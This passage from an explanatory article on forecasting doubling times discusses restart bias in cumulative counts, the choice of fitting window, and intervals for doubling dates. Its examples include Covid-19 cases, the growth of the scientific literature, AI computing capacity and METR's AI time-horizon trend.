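A week after counting began, the cumulative count suggested an alarming outbreak whether the epidemic was growing fast or dying out. The confidence intervals were also misleading. For the growing epidemic, the 95% interval from the seven-day count was 1.63 to 1.94 days, far below the true doubling time of 6.9 days.

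Anzai and Nishiura derived a formula for the effect. Let i be the infections on the day the count restarts, and let that one day's cases be the starting total. After τ more days the count includes everything since one day before the restart, which is

(i/r)(e^(rτ) − e^(−r))

A doubling time d would turn the starting total i into i × 2^(τ/d) over the same τ days. Setting these equal, cancelling i and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

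d = τ / log₂[(e^(rτ) − e^(−r)) / r]

They propose this as the replacement for ln 2 / r when the data are cumulative cases. With r = 0.1 and τ = 6, which covers seven days of cases including the first, it gives 1.9 days, close to the 1.8 from the fit. A cumulative count doubles quickly after a restart even if the epidemic isn't growing. If the number of cases is the same every day, the count six days after the restart is seven times the first day's count. That is 2.8 doublings, or one every 2.1 days. As τ increases, the formula approaches ln 2 / r, but slowly. At r = 0.1 it gives 5.0 days after 60 days and 6.5 after a year.

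In principle, the formula can also be used to calculate the growth rate from a doubling time. Anzai and Nishiura tested this on a 75-day simulation. Using the whole series, they estimated a true growth rate of 0.1 a day as 0.103. When they used only the latest seven days, an epidemic shrinking at 0.1 a day appeared flat, and a flat one appeared to be growing at 0.102 a day. They conclude that the growth rate is probably a less biased measure than the doubling time.

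Their warning about short periods applies to counts that restart from zero. If a forecaster keeps the full total from the same 60-day simulation and measures its growth over only the last seven days, the estimated doubling time for the growing epidemic is 6.9 days, which is correct. For the shrinking epidemic, the estimate is 53 days, instead of the 2 days given by a restarted count. That is still too short as a forecast, since new infections are falling and the total would take about 173 days to double. But it doesn't suggest explosive growth, because the total includes older cases.

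The usual formula is often accurate enough for an outbreak that officials have counted from the beginning. *The challenges of modeling and forecasting the spread of COVID-19* (Bertozzi, Franco and colleagues, 2020) applies ln 2 / r directly to cumulative infections, as most epidemiologists do. If an outbreak doubles every three days and the count starts on its first day, then after 15 days the total's growth rate is only about 3% higher than that of daily infections. The formula is less accurate when growth is slow or counting starts late, and both are true of the scientific literature.

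### Price, May and the literature before the count

In 1950 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price told a congress in Amsterdam that scientific literature grows exponentially. His evidence, published the following year in *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science* (Price 1951), included a running total of the summaries of new physics papers in *Physics Abstracts*, counted from 1 January 1900. Between 1920 and 1937 the total followed an exponential closely, and he gave ten or eleven years as the typical doubling time. He also used a historical bibliography to count papers in a narrow field, the theory of determinants and matrices. The total number of papers doubled every 11.8 years from a single paper in 1760 until 1880, after which the field added papers at a roughly constant rate.

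Price liked cumulative totals because "smoothing is automatically effected without loss of accuracy". They do smooth the data, but they also depend on when counting began. He calculated that, at the current rate of publication, scientists could have produced all previous work in about sixteen years. This figure is the total stock divided by annual additions, N/I. Multiplying it by ln 2 gives 11.1 years, which is consistent with his doubling time. If the stock leaves out older papers, N/I and the doubling time estimated from it are both too small.

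In his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science*, Price plotted running totals for four abstracting services, *Chemical Abstracts*, *Biological Abstracts*, *Physics Abstracts* and *Mathematical Reviews*, and found a doubling time of about 15 years. All the curves rose steeply at first. Any count that begins at zero does this, even when the additions grow at a steady rate, but Price interpreted it as a burst of early expansion before growth settled down. Pendlebury, in *Science's Go-Go Growth*, quotes the book as saying that the number of journals doubles every 10 to 15 years. According to Wallis (1968), in *The Rate of Growth of Mathematics During Four Centuries*, Price thought that low-grade work doubled in about ten years and work of very high quality in about twice that.

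In *Quantitative Growth of the Mathematical Literature* (*Science*, 30 December 1966), the mathematician Kenneth May objected to Price that a total counted from an abstracting journal's first issue leaves out earlier literature and so exaggerates growth. May estimated that the mathematical literature had grown about 2.5% a year since 1868, doubling about every 28 years.

The same literature can produce both doubling times. If mathematicians increase their output by 2.5% a year and a running total of it starts from zero, the total will be growing at 11.3% a year after ten years, a doubling time of 6.1 years. After twenty years it will be growing at 6.4% a year, a doubling time of 10.9 years. *Mathematical Reviews* started in 1940, so it was twenty years old when Price was preparing his book.

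Its yearly figures appear in *Mathematical Literature*, an article by the mathematician A. J. Lohwater in the April 1967 issue of *Library Trends*. The article lists 2,224 reviews for 1940 and 1,795 for 1945, a wartime drop. The running total nevertheless doubled in 1941 and had more than doubled again by the end of 1944. From the end of 1950 to the end of 1956, it grew from 32,648 to 74,313, a doubling time of 5.1 years.

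I0/r gives a rough estimate of the size of the older literature. If mathematics had always grown at May's 2.5% a year, the stock before 1940 would have been about 2,224/0.025, or 89,000 papers. Adding these to both totals gives 121,648 and 163,313, and raises the doubling time from 5.1 years to 14. The rest of the gap to May's 28 years comes from real growth, since the number of reviews per year rose from 4,842 to 7,977 as research picked up after the war. The estimate of 89,000 depends on the assumption of steady growth, but even half as many older papers would raise the doubling time above nine years.

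The bias could account for much of Price's result in physics as well. If physicists had increased their output by 5% a year from 1900 onwards, annual output would have doubled every 13.9 years, while a total starting at zero in 1900 would have doubled every 10.4 years between 1920 and 1937. On a logarithmic chart, that total would stay within about 4% of a straight line joining its end points, so the bend would be very hard to see. But if Price's line was as straight as he thought, the additions were growing at the same rate as the total, and physics did grow that fast between the wars. The correction for chemistry is modest. *Chemical Abstracts* began in 1907, so its total was 53 years old by 1960, and a measured doubling time of 15 years at that age implies a true one of about 17. This is close to Bornmann and colleagues' much later estimate of 17.3 years for the literature as a whole.

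Wallis cited May's note and added that the size of the error depends on the growth rate multiplied by the length of the period (rt in the formula above), so slower growth needs a longer record. His own line for mathematics, drawn by eye, rose from 1 to 30 in three centuries, which means a doubling every 61 years. At that pace, a count that started from zero would need about 270 years, longer than any abstracting journal has existed, before its growth rate was within 5% of the true one.

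Lohwater went further than May and denied that mathematics was growing exponentially at all. He argued from the figures in *Mathematical Reviews* that growth was linear, with the number of items added rising by about 500 each year. The total was therefore still curving upwards. Price had also found linear growth, in determinants after 1880, but there the total itself rose in a straight line, so the additions were constant.

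### The world's stock of AI computing power

The research institute Epoch AI publishes current estimates of both a stock and its additions. The stock is the total computing capacity of the AI chips that the major designers have supplied. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) puts its growth at about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The additions are the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) puts their growth at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Both titles can be true at once, though they may look contradictory or as if one updates the other.

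As continuous rates, the stock grows at ln 3.3 = 1.19 a year and the additions at ln 2.5 = 0.92. The stock can't keep growing faster than its additions for long. If the additions keep growing at the same rate, the stock's growth rate, I/N, falls towards 0.92 and its doubling time rises from 7 months towards 9. The next three doublings would take 7.5, 8.2 and 8.6 months, so the stock would grow eightfold in 24 months, compared with 21 months at a constant doubling time of 7 months.

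The 3.3 is an average since 2022, however, so it includes a surge in 2023, when additions grew roughly sixfold (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The stock is therefore probably growing more slowly now than the average. If the stock was growing between 3.3 and 6 times a year at the start of 2024, and additions have grown 2.5 times a year since then, the formula implies that the stock grew 2.6 to 2.7 times over the year to mid-2026. This agrees well with a separate Epoch estimate by Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, that computing capacity grew 2.6 times over the same year in which the capacity to run AI models grew 4.6 times.

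The stock is growing 2.6-fold a year, which means it doubles in 8.7 months, so its doubling time has already risen most of the way from 7 months to 9. Once the doubling time reaches 9 months, an eightfold increase would take about 27 months. It is less clear whether additions will keep growing at their current pace. Bogaart and colleagues mention some evidence that this growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

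## How the fitting window changes the doubling time

The world's AI computing capacity has doubled every 7 months on average since 2022, but growth over the latest year alone implies a doubling time of nearly 9 months. Most of the difference comes from the fitting window.

A short window contains few data points, so chance events can change the estimate a lot. A longer window averages them out but includes growth rates that no longer hold. Predicting when the count will next double requires the current growth rate, and there are few data points from the recent period that describes it best.

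### Noise against lag

Stosic (2020), in *Phenomenological analysis of the 2020 COVID-19 outbreak dynamics*, estimated doubling times for Italy's confirmed cases in March 2020 by fitting an exponential to each day and the days just before it, using windows of 2 to 10 days. The shortest windows gave doubling times that jumped from day to day. The two-day window gave no usable figure for 12 March, because Italy's total was 12,462 on both 11 and 12 March, which makes the doubling time infinite. Longer windows gave smoother curves that reacted later. Stosic chose ten days and accepted a nine-day lag that could hide abrupt changes.

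The oldest data in a ten-day window are nine days old, so after an abrupt change in the growth rate, the estimate blends the old rate with the new one until nine days have passed. If the growth rate drifts steadily, the estimate lags by only four and a half days, because the slope of the fitted line equals the growth rate at the middle of the window.

How much noise a longer window removes depends on the kind of error. If the errors in ln N are independent, the standard error of the slope is about a thirteenth as large with ten days of data as with two. If chance affects the growth itself, so that errors carry over from day to day, the standard error falls only to about a third.

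In a simple case one can calculate the best length. Suppose a catalogue's growth rate is falling by 0.01 a year, and its monthly changes in ln N scatter around that trend with a standard deviation σ of 0.003. The forecaster averages the latest w monthly changes. Chance gives this average a variance of σ²/w. The average also describes the middle of the window, w/2 months ago, so it is too high by δw/2, where δ is the amount by which the monthly growth rate falls each month. The expected squared error is

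σ²/w + (δw/2)²

and it is smallest when

w³ = 2σ²/δ²

Here δ is 0.01/144, or 0.00007, and the best window is about 15 months.

| Window | Typical error from chance (in r per year) | Error from old data (in r per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| 15 months | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| 5 years | 0.005 | 0.025 |

If the true rate is now 0.10 a year, the five-year window will give about 0.125, and so a doubling time of 5.5 years instead of 6.9. The five-year estimate also has the smallest standard error of the three, so it will look the most trustworthy. Because of the cube, the best length doesn't depend very strongly on the drift. If a catalogue's growth slows half as fast, the best window is only about 60% longer. The main difficulty is that the forecaster has to estimate δ from the same noisy data.

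### Covid-19 cases in China outside Hubei

The Covid-19 outbreak in China in early 2020 is a good example because its growth rate changed within days. *Doubling Time of the COVID-19 Epidemic by Province, China* (Muniz-Rodriguez, Chowell and colleagues, 2020) compiles in its appendix the totals that provincial health commissions published each day. Outside Hubei, the province where the outbreak began, the total was 26 on 20 January, when nationwide reporting started. It was 585 on 24 January, 4,637 on 31 January, 5,396 on 1 February and 10,507 on 9 February.

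For each of four windows, the table shows the doubling time from the two-point formula and the projected date of the next doubling. That date is the first day whose closing total should be at least twice the last total in the window.

| Window | Doubling time (days) | Last total | Projected doubling | Actual doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 24 January | 0.9 | 585 | 25 January | 26 January |
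| 24 to 31 January | 2.3 | 4,637 | 3 February | 7 February |
| 1 to 9 February | 8.3 | 10,507 | 18 February | None in that wave |
| 20 January to 9 February | 2.3 | 10,507 | 12 February | None in that wave |

The cumulative count outside Hubei, published daily by China's National Health Commission, levelled off at about 13,000 around the beginning of March. The last two projections, both for 21,014 cases, were far too high. The window covering the whole period gave the worst projection because it averaged the fast growth of the first days with the much slower growth of February. Its doubling time of 2.3 days matches that of the last week of January, when the period was only half over.

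Daily new cases would have been a better warning than any of these windows. New cases outside Hubei peaked at 879 on 3 February and had dropped to 409 by 9 February. A line fitted to the logarithms of the last seven days' new cases has a slope of about −0.12 a day. If new cases kept shrinking at that rate, about 3,400 more (409/0.12) would follow, bringing the total to 13,900. That is less than a third above the figure for 9 February and close to where the count stopped.

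Muniz-Rodriguez and colleagues measured how long each successive doubling took, rather than fitting a line. Starting from the 26 cases of 20 January, they found eight doublings, which took 0.59, 0.86, 0.98, 1.00, 1.30, 1.98, 2.55 and 4.53 days. The average doubling time was 1.79 days, with a 95% interval of 1.52 to 2.25. They then repeated the calculation from 23 January, to allow for the time provinces had needed to build up testing. The average rose to 2.90 days, with an interval of 2.62 to 3.24. The two intervals don't overlap, although the windows differ only by the first three days.

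Starting a day earlier, on 19 January, reduced the average doubling time outside Hubei to 1.34 days, because confirmed cases rose from 1 to 26 in one day, which is more than four doublings. In Hubei, extending the window back to 31 December instead raised the average from 2.54 days to 4.06, because the province reported exactly 41 cases every day from 10 to 15 January and its reported count took 17 days to double for the first time.

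Muniz-Rodriguez and colleagues judged their results robust for their purpose because the later start made no significant difference for individual provinces. That seems fair, since they wanted to know whether the spread was slowing, and it was under every start date. But the gap between 1.79 and 2.90 days matters a good deal for estimating a doubling date. Their intervals come from simulating random variation around the average doubling time with a fixed window, so they don't include the uncertainty about where the window should begin.

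### Moving the end and moving the start

The start and end of a window cause different problems. Early data may come from a time when counts were tiny, officials were still setting up reporting, or the count had just restarted from zero. Late data are more relevant, but growth may have begun to slow by then. Ma and colleagues separated the two effects in their simulated epidemics by moving one end of the window at a time.

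They first fixed the start at the beginning of the epidemic and moved the end later. The plain exponential was the first of their four curves to depart from the true rate. The curves that level off stayed close to the true rate until the peak of the epidemic, and past the peak when fitted to daily or weekly cases.

The simplest of these, the logistic curve, shows why. If c is the total number of cases and K the final total, the logistic curve has

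c′ = rc(1 − c/K)

where c′ is the rate of new cases. The total therefore grows at r(1 − c/K), and new cases grow at r(1 − 2c/K). When the epidemic has reached only 5% of its final size, new cases are already growing 10% more slowly than at the start. At a quarter of the final size they grow half as fast, and at half of it they stop growing. With r at 0.12 a day, as in the simulations, the doubling time of new cases goes from 5.8 days to 6.4 at the 5% mark and 11.6 at the quarter mark. An exponential fitted over the whole stretch averages all of these.

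Ma and colleagues then fixed the end of the window at the peak and moved the start from the first day to four data points before the peak. The exponential curve always underestimated the initial growth rate, and its estimate depended heavily on the start. With case data, the other curves gave nearly the same estimate whatever the start. With death data, their estimates changed as the start moved later, and changed least for a logistic curve that allows for the delay between infection and death.

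They concluded that epidemiologists should not use the pure exponential because its intervals are far too narrow, its estimates soon move away from the true value, and it is hard to tell where the best window ends. For case counts, they recommend the logistic or Richards curve. The Richards curve replaces c/K with (c/K)^a so that the data can determine how abruptly growth slows.

This advice only partly applies to doubling dates. Ma and colleagues wanted the initial growth rate, which describes how fast a disease spreads before many people are immune. Projecting the next doubling requires the current rate and its likely course. A logistic curve gives those too, but only by estimating the final size, K, and a catalogue of papers or software flaws has no obvious final size. The epidemics that Ma and colleagues simulated also slowed only because fewer people were left to infect. They warn that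 public health measures can change the growth rate suddenly and need to be handled separately.

### Ways of choosing a window

Choosing the window by how well a straight line fits the logarithms, as many analysts do, doesn't help on the Chinese series. Log-linear regression on the first three windows in the table gives nearly the same doubling times as the two-point formula, with R² of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. A forecaster could defend any of the three by its fit, yet their doubling times range from 0.9 to 8.3 days. In the last of them, the line explains 97% of the variation even though the total's daily growth fell from about 12% to 4%. Ma and colleagues point out that such rules are ad hoc and that the exponential phase of an epidemic usually contains very few data points.

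Another approach is to look for breakpoints, the dates at which the growth rate changes. The analyst fits two joined lines to ln N, tries every possible date for the join, and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. Adding breaks always improves the fit, so the method needs a penalty for each one, or a test of whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. The forecast then uses only the last segment. This works best when growth changes abruptly and the last change is some way in the past. A recent break is important but hard to detect, because few data follow it. In a running total, correlated errors can bend the line for months, and the method can mistake these bends for breaks. It is safer to use monthly changes in ln N, or the additions.

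A smoother lets the growth rate vary from day to day. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in control of Covid-19*, modelled daily cases as proportional to e^s(t), where s(t) is a flexible smooth curve. The slope of s on any day is the growth rate of daily cases. They compared this model with a constant growth rate in fifteen European countries up to late March 2020. A constant rate was plausible in six. In another six the doubling time lengthened fairly smoothly, and in Germany, the Netherlands and the UK it went up and down.

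Setting how much the smoother can bend amounts to choosing how many neighbouring days influence each estimate, so it still involves choosing a window. Pellis and colleagues warn against extrapolating the curve beyond the data, and say that estimates may be distorted near the edges. Those edges include the latest day, which is the one a forecaster cares about.

For this reason they also fitted a plain exponential to a fixed window, the first nine days after a country's total reached 25. They started the window nine days later in the UK and Romania to suit local conditions, so even this rule needed some judgement. In the UK, daily cases grew at about 0.22 a day, doubling in just over three days, for nine days after the government first asked people with symptoms to isolate, and then growth slowed. The fitted exponentials for the UK and Italy stayed reasonably accurate for only two days past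 the end of the window, less than one doubling time.

Economists have studied the problem in general terms. Pesaran and Timmermann (2007), in *Selection of estimation window in the presence of breaks*, showed that it can be best to keep some data from before a break, even though those data come from a different regime. They bias the forecast but reduce its variance. Averages of monthly changes in ln N make a simple example. Suppose the growth rate changed by Δ a month k months ago, and the forecaster is considering whether to include m months from before the change. Using only the recent months gives a squared error of σ²/k. Including the older ones gives

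σ²/(k + m) + Δ²m²/(k + m)²

and this is smaller whenever

Δ² < σ²(1/k + 1/m)

The right-hand side is the variance of the difference between the two periods' averages, so the old data are worth keeping when the change in growth is smaller than the standard error of its estimate. With σ at 0.003, six months of data since the break and 24 months before it, the threshold is a change of about 0.016 in the yearly growth rate. The older data are worth keeping for a catalogue whose rate fell from 0.12 to 0.11, but not for one whose rate fell from 0.12 to 0.08.

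In practice nobody knows the date or size of the break, so Pesaran and Timmermann proposed methods that don't depend on finding it exactly. In cross-validation, the forecaster holds back the latest data, forecasts them from windows of several lengths, and picks the length with the smallest errors. The forecaster can instead combine the forecasts from all the windows, weighting them equally or giving more weight to those that did well on the held-back data.

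Combining windows protects against an unlucky choice, but it can't correct an error that all of them share. In the Chinese series, five windows ending on 9 February and starting on 20, 24 and 28 January and 1 and 5 February give an average growth rate of 0.149 a day, or a doubling time of 4.7 days. Growth had been slowing throughout, so all five windows underestimated how long the total would take to double. The average must be taken over growth rates rather than doubling times, because a single window with almost no growth has a very long doubling time that would dominate the result.

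### Windows chosen after seeing the result

The usual confidence interval assumes that the forecaster chose the window before looking at the data. If the forecaster tries several windows and reports the most striking result, the interval is invalid even if the growth model is correct.

Suppose a catalogue has grown at a constant rate for five years. An analyst splits the record into ten half-year windows, computes a correct 95% interval for each, and reports the window with the fastest growth as the current trend. For any one window, the interval lies entirely above the true rate 2.5% of the time. For the fastest of ten, the chance is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. Ten overlapping windows raise the chance less because they share data, but there are many more of them to try. Searching for a breakpoint and then fitting the last segment has the same flaw, because the search tends to pick dates at which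 chance made the growth rate look different.

The forecaster can set a rule for choosing the window before seeing the data, such as using the latest 24 complete months. Alternatively, the forecaster can simulate the whole procedure, including the choice of window, by generating many artificial histories, searching each one for a window in the same way, and using the spread of the resulting estimates as the interval. This takes more work, but the interval then accounts for the uncertainty added by the search.

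The forecaster can also publish the results for every reasonable window. This table gives two-point doubling times in days for the Chinese series, with starts and ends four days apart.

| Start | End 24 Jan | End 28 Jan | End 1 Feb | End 5 Feb | End 9 Feb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Jan | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 24 Jan | | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 28 Jan | | | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| 1 Feb | | | | 6.3 | 8.3 |
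| 5 Feb | | | | | 12.1 |

If growth were exponential, every cell would show the same doubling time, apart from noise. Instead, the doubling time rises along every row as the window ends later, and down every column as it starts later. The five four-day windows on the diagonal give 0.9, 2.0, 3.4, 6.3 and 12.1 days, so the doubling time itself nearly doubled every four days. No choice of window can correct for this slowing growth. The doubling times in the last column would put the next doubling between 12 and 22 February, and even 22 February was too early.

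When growth is constant but the data are noisy, the short windows near the table's diagonal give doubling times that scatter both high and low, while the long windows in the top right corner settle on a common value. When the growth rate changes once, the windows that begin after the change agree with one another and differ from the rest. In a real forecast, the table should also mark the window the forecaster chose in advance and give the doubling date for each window that runs up to the present.

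### The scientific literature

A window spanning centuries can mix periods that have very little in common. Bornmann and colleagues' doubling time of 17.3 years for the scientific literature is an average over such periods. When they let the growth rate change at breakpoints, models with four or five segments fitted best. They linked the segments to economic and political developments such as industrialisation and the Second World War. In the most recent segment, which starts in the early 1950s, growth is about 5% a year, a doubling time of 14 years.

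A forecast from 2020 would therefore put the next doubling in 2034 using the last segment and in 2037 using the whole record. The last segment is the better basis because it covers seventy years, long enough that noise hardly matters, and data from before 1950 are of little use for predicting how many papers today's universities will publish. The remaining risk is that growth has changed again too recently to show up as a separate segment.

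### The length of tasks that AI models can do

The window matters just as much for a series with only a few years of data. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A time horizon is a measured level, not a running total, so it could fall from one model to the next, and the distinction between stock and additions doesn't apply. METR still fits a line to the logarithms of the time horizons against the models' release dates.

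METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives doubling times for three start dates, for METR's original set of 170 tasks and for a new set of 228.

| Models released | Original tasks (days) | New tasks (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (95% interval 162 to 223) | 197 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

On the new tasks, moving the start of the fitting window from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by more than half, from 197 days to 89. The time horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 197 days, 6.9-fold at 131 days, and 17-fold at 89 days. METR did not retest models from before 2023, so the fit from 2019 uses those models' results on the original tasks.

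Later data have not changed the results much. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026. According to a dashboard by Dror Poleg, a version of METR's results file with models up to April gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. Estimates for single years had already suggested an acceleration. In the LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

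The start date matters far more here than some other choices that critics have examined. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as known exactly. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertain human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons themselves could shift more. A systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons of all models by the same factor of 2.3, without changing the slope of the trend.

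However, the scale may distort the recent windows. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI models, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's new estimates for two 2023 versions of GPT-4 are about 3.5 minutes. A window that starts there includes the easy stretch, so the scale may account for part of the faster growth since 2023.

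The newest points are the least certain, and a doubling time fitted to a short, recent window depends heavily on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

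In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra had to choose between the two trends to forecast the longest time horizon a model would reach by the end of the year. The best model then had a time horizon of about five hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours because recent growth might be faster. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for a model released two and a half months after the previous best. Those two models alone would give a doubling time of about two months, but the 95% interval for the newer one ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings.

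## From a growth rate to a date with upper and lower bounds

Uncertainty about the growth rate, whether from noise or the choice of window, carries through unevenly to the doubling date. If a total grows at r = 0.15 a year, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.22, its doubling time is ln 2 / 0.15, or 4.6 years. At 0.22 it is 3.2 years, and at 0.08 it is 8.7. Counting from 1 January 2026, the best estimate is August 2030, with an early bound of February 2029 and a late bound of August 2034. Although the interval for r is symmetric, the interval for the date extends 1.5 years before the best estimate and 4 years after it.

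The late side of the interval is longer because the doubling time rises faster and faster as growth slows. Cutting the growth rate from 0.15 to 0.08 adds four years to the doubling time, and cutting it by the same amount again, to 0.01, adds another 61 years. At zero the total never doubles, so if the interval for r reaches zero, the doubling date has an early bound but no late one.

Converting both ends of the interval for r with ln 2 / r preserves its confidence level, because ln 2 / r always falls as r rises. But if the interval for r is too narrow, as intervals from regressions on a running total usually are, the interval for the date will also be too narrow.

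The calculations so far assume that r is the growth rate of the total. If r is instead the growth rate of the additions, the range is much narrower. For the earlier catalogue, with 300,000 records and 40,000 additions a year, it is 4.4 to 5.9 years. The late bound is then open only if the additions might shrink at 13.3% a year or faster.

### The delta method and Fieller's interval

Many analysts report a doubling time with a symmetrical margin, such as 4.6 ± 2.2 years. The margin usually comes from the delta method, which treats the curve ln 2 / r as a straight line near the estimate:

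standard error of d ≈ (ln 2 / r²) × standard error of r

In the example, this gives 2.5 to 6.8 years. Both bounds are too early, the early one by about eight months and the late one by almost two years.

The delta interval's overall coverage is reasonably good, at about 93% if estimates of r scatter normally around a true value of 0.15 with the standard error implied here, about 0.036. But whenever it misses, the total doubles later than the interval's upper bound. When the interval for r runs from 0 to 0.14, the delta method gives a doubling time of 0 to 20 years, while inversion gives at least 5 years with no upper limit.

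Dividing by an uncertain number also causes problems for ratios other than doubling times. *Ratios* (Franz, 2007) reviews the methods researchers use for ratios of measured quantities. In one published data set, the exact method gave an upper limit of 498 for a ratio, while all the others gave limits below 10, because the denominator was only just distinguishable from zero. Statisticians have proved that any method that always returns finite limits can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level. In Franz's simulations, the delta method worked well when the standard error of the denominator was less than a third of its value. The example meets this condition, with a standard error of 0.036 and a denominator of 0.15.

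The exact method is Fieller's, and it also handles uncertainty about the height of the fitted line. Finding the date at which a line reaches a given height is a case of inverse prediction: a regression normally predicts the height from the date, and here the forecaster wants the date from the height. Suppose log-linear regression on n totals gives a line that reaches ln(2N0) at the date t*. Fieller's interval for that date is

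t* + [g(t* − t̄) ± (qs/r) √((t* − t̄)²/S + (1 − g)/n)] / (1 − g)

where t̄ is the average date in the fitting window, S is the sum of squared distances of the dates from t̄, s is the standard deviation of the residuals, and q is the multiplier for the chosen confidence level, about 2 for 95%. The quantity g is q²s²/(r²S), the square of the margin on r divided by r. In the example it is (0.07/0.15)², or 0.22. Setting g to zero gives the delta method. If the height of the line is known exactly, the formula reduces to inverting the two ends of the interval for r.

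On a chart, the bounds are the dates at which a horizontal line at the target enters and leaves the band around the fitted line. Greenwell and Schubert Kabban (2014), in *investr*, a software package for inverse prediction, give an example with 32 water samples of known arsenic content. A new sample with a field-test reading of 3.0 has an estimated true content of 2.93, with a 90% interval of 2.60 to 3.26. The delta method gives the same limits to within 0.001 because the line is well determined. When the slope is not significantly different from zero, g is 1 or more, there are no finite bounds, and the package returns an infinite interval or an error message.

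Fieller's interval is exact only if the errors are independent and normal, which the errors in a running total are not. For a doubling date, it is mainly useful for showing when there is no late bound.

### Reading dates off a forecast

A forecaster who has a band of future totals can get the date's bounds directly, using a rule that holds for any stock that never falls:

the total has doubled on or before date t if and only if N(t) ≥ 2N0

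A cumulative total that started at N0 is at least 2N0 on a given date exactly when it has doubled by that date, so the two events have the same probability. Suppose the 95th-percentile curve of the forecast reaches 2N0 on 1 March 2029. The total then has a 5% chance of having doubled by that day, so 1 March 2029 is the 5th percentile of the doubling date. The 95th-percentile curve therefore gives the early bound, the median curve gives the median date, and the 5th-percentile curve gives the late bound. A 90% interval for the total at each date becomes a 90% interval for the doubling date.

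The rule doesn't hold for quantities that can go down. A river may rise above flood level and drop back before the next measurement, and a measured level such as METR's time horizon can do the same. For such quantities, Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) prove in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that the separate distributions for each date, however accurate, can't determine when the series first crosses a threshold. Infinitely many sets of possible paths have the same distribution on each date but cross at different times. A cumulative count doesn't have this problem because a path that has crossed the threshold by date t is still above it at t.

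The lower curve may never reach the target within the forecast. The late bound is then open, and an honest report would be something like "March 2029 at the earliest, and possibly not before 2040". Using the last date of the forecast as the late bound would overstate confidence. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) looks at forecasts, up to 168 hours ahead, of when a river will first pass a flood level. Open bounds are the normal case there, since in over 81% of the 665 forecasts the river had not passed even the minor flood level by the end. The forecast probabilities are known only up to hour 168, and the method scores each forecast only over that period.

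The UK Health Security Agency's *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* (2021) used a similar convention. It put the growth of infections in England at 1% to 3% a day, with 90% probability, and gave the doubling time as "24 days to flat". The agency called any doubling time over 40 days flat, and at 1% a day infections double in about 70 days. For Wales the range was −1% to +1%, and the entry was just "Flat". Inverting that range gives all doubling times and all halving times above about 70 days, which is the two-sided infinite interval that Fieller's method can produce.

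### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

Even if a forecaster knew the average growth rate exactly, the doubling date would be uncertain, because growth varies from year to year. Free Range Stats' *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) lists five sources of forecast error: random variation in individual observations, errors in the parameter estimates, uncertainty about settings such as the number of lags, uncertainty about whether the model was right for the past, and uncertainty about whether it will stay right. A confidence interval for r usually covers only the errors in the parameter estimates, while a prediction interval should ideally cover all five.

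Inverting a confidence interval for the growth rate r gives bounds on when the expected total will double, but people who ask for a doubling date nearly always mean the date when the actual total will double.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, give a formula that combines the parameter error with future randomness. They applied it to the costs of technologies, but it works the same way for any quantity whose logarithm moves by a constant average amount each year plus independent noise, a process called a random walk with drift. The forecaster averages the last m yearly changes in the logarithm to get r and projects it h years ahead. The error in the forecast has two parts. The estimate of r is off by a random amount with variance K²/m, and h years of growth multiply that error by h. The h future shocks, each with variance K², add up as well. The two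 parts are independent, so

variance of the forecast error = K²(h + h²/m)

Here K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in the logarithm, and m is the number of those changes, so ten changes require eleven yearly totals. In short forecasts, most of the uncertainty comes from future shocks. The error in r contributes more once the forecast covers more years than the data (h greater than m).

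Suppose a total has grown at an average of 0.15 a year over ten yearly changes, with K = 0.05. Five years ahead, the forecast is 0.75 in logarithms, slightly more than a doubling. Its variance is 0.0025 × (5 + 2.5), or 0.019, and its standard deviation 0.14. To get the bounds on the date, find the values of h for which

0.15h ± 2.26 × 0.05 × √(h + h²/10) = ln 2

The multiplier is 2.26 instead of 1.96 because K itself is estimated from ten changes. The solutions are 3.1 and 7.3 years. The crossing rule fails if the random walk falls, but a fall in any given year would take a shock of three standard deviations here.

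| What the 95% interval allows for | Early bound | Late bound |
|---|---|---|
| Error in r only | 3.7 years (September 2029) | 6.1 years (January 2032) |
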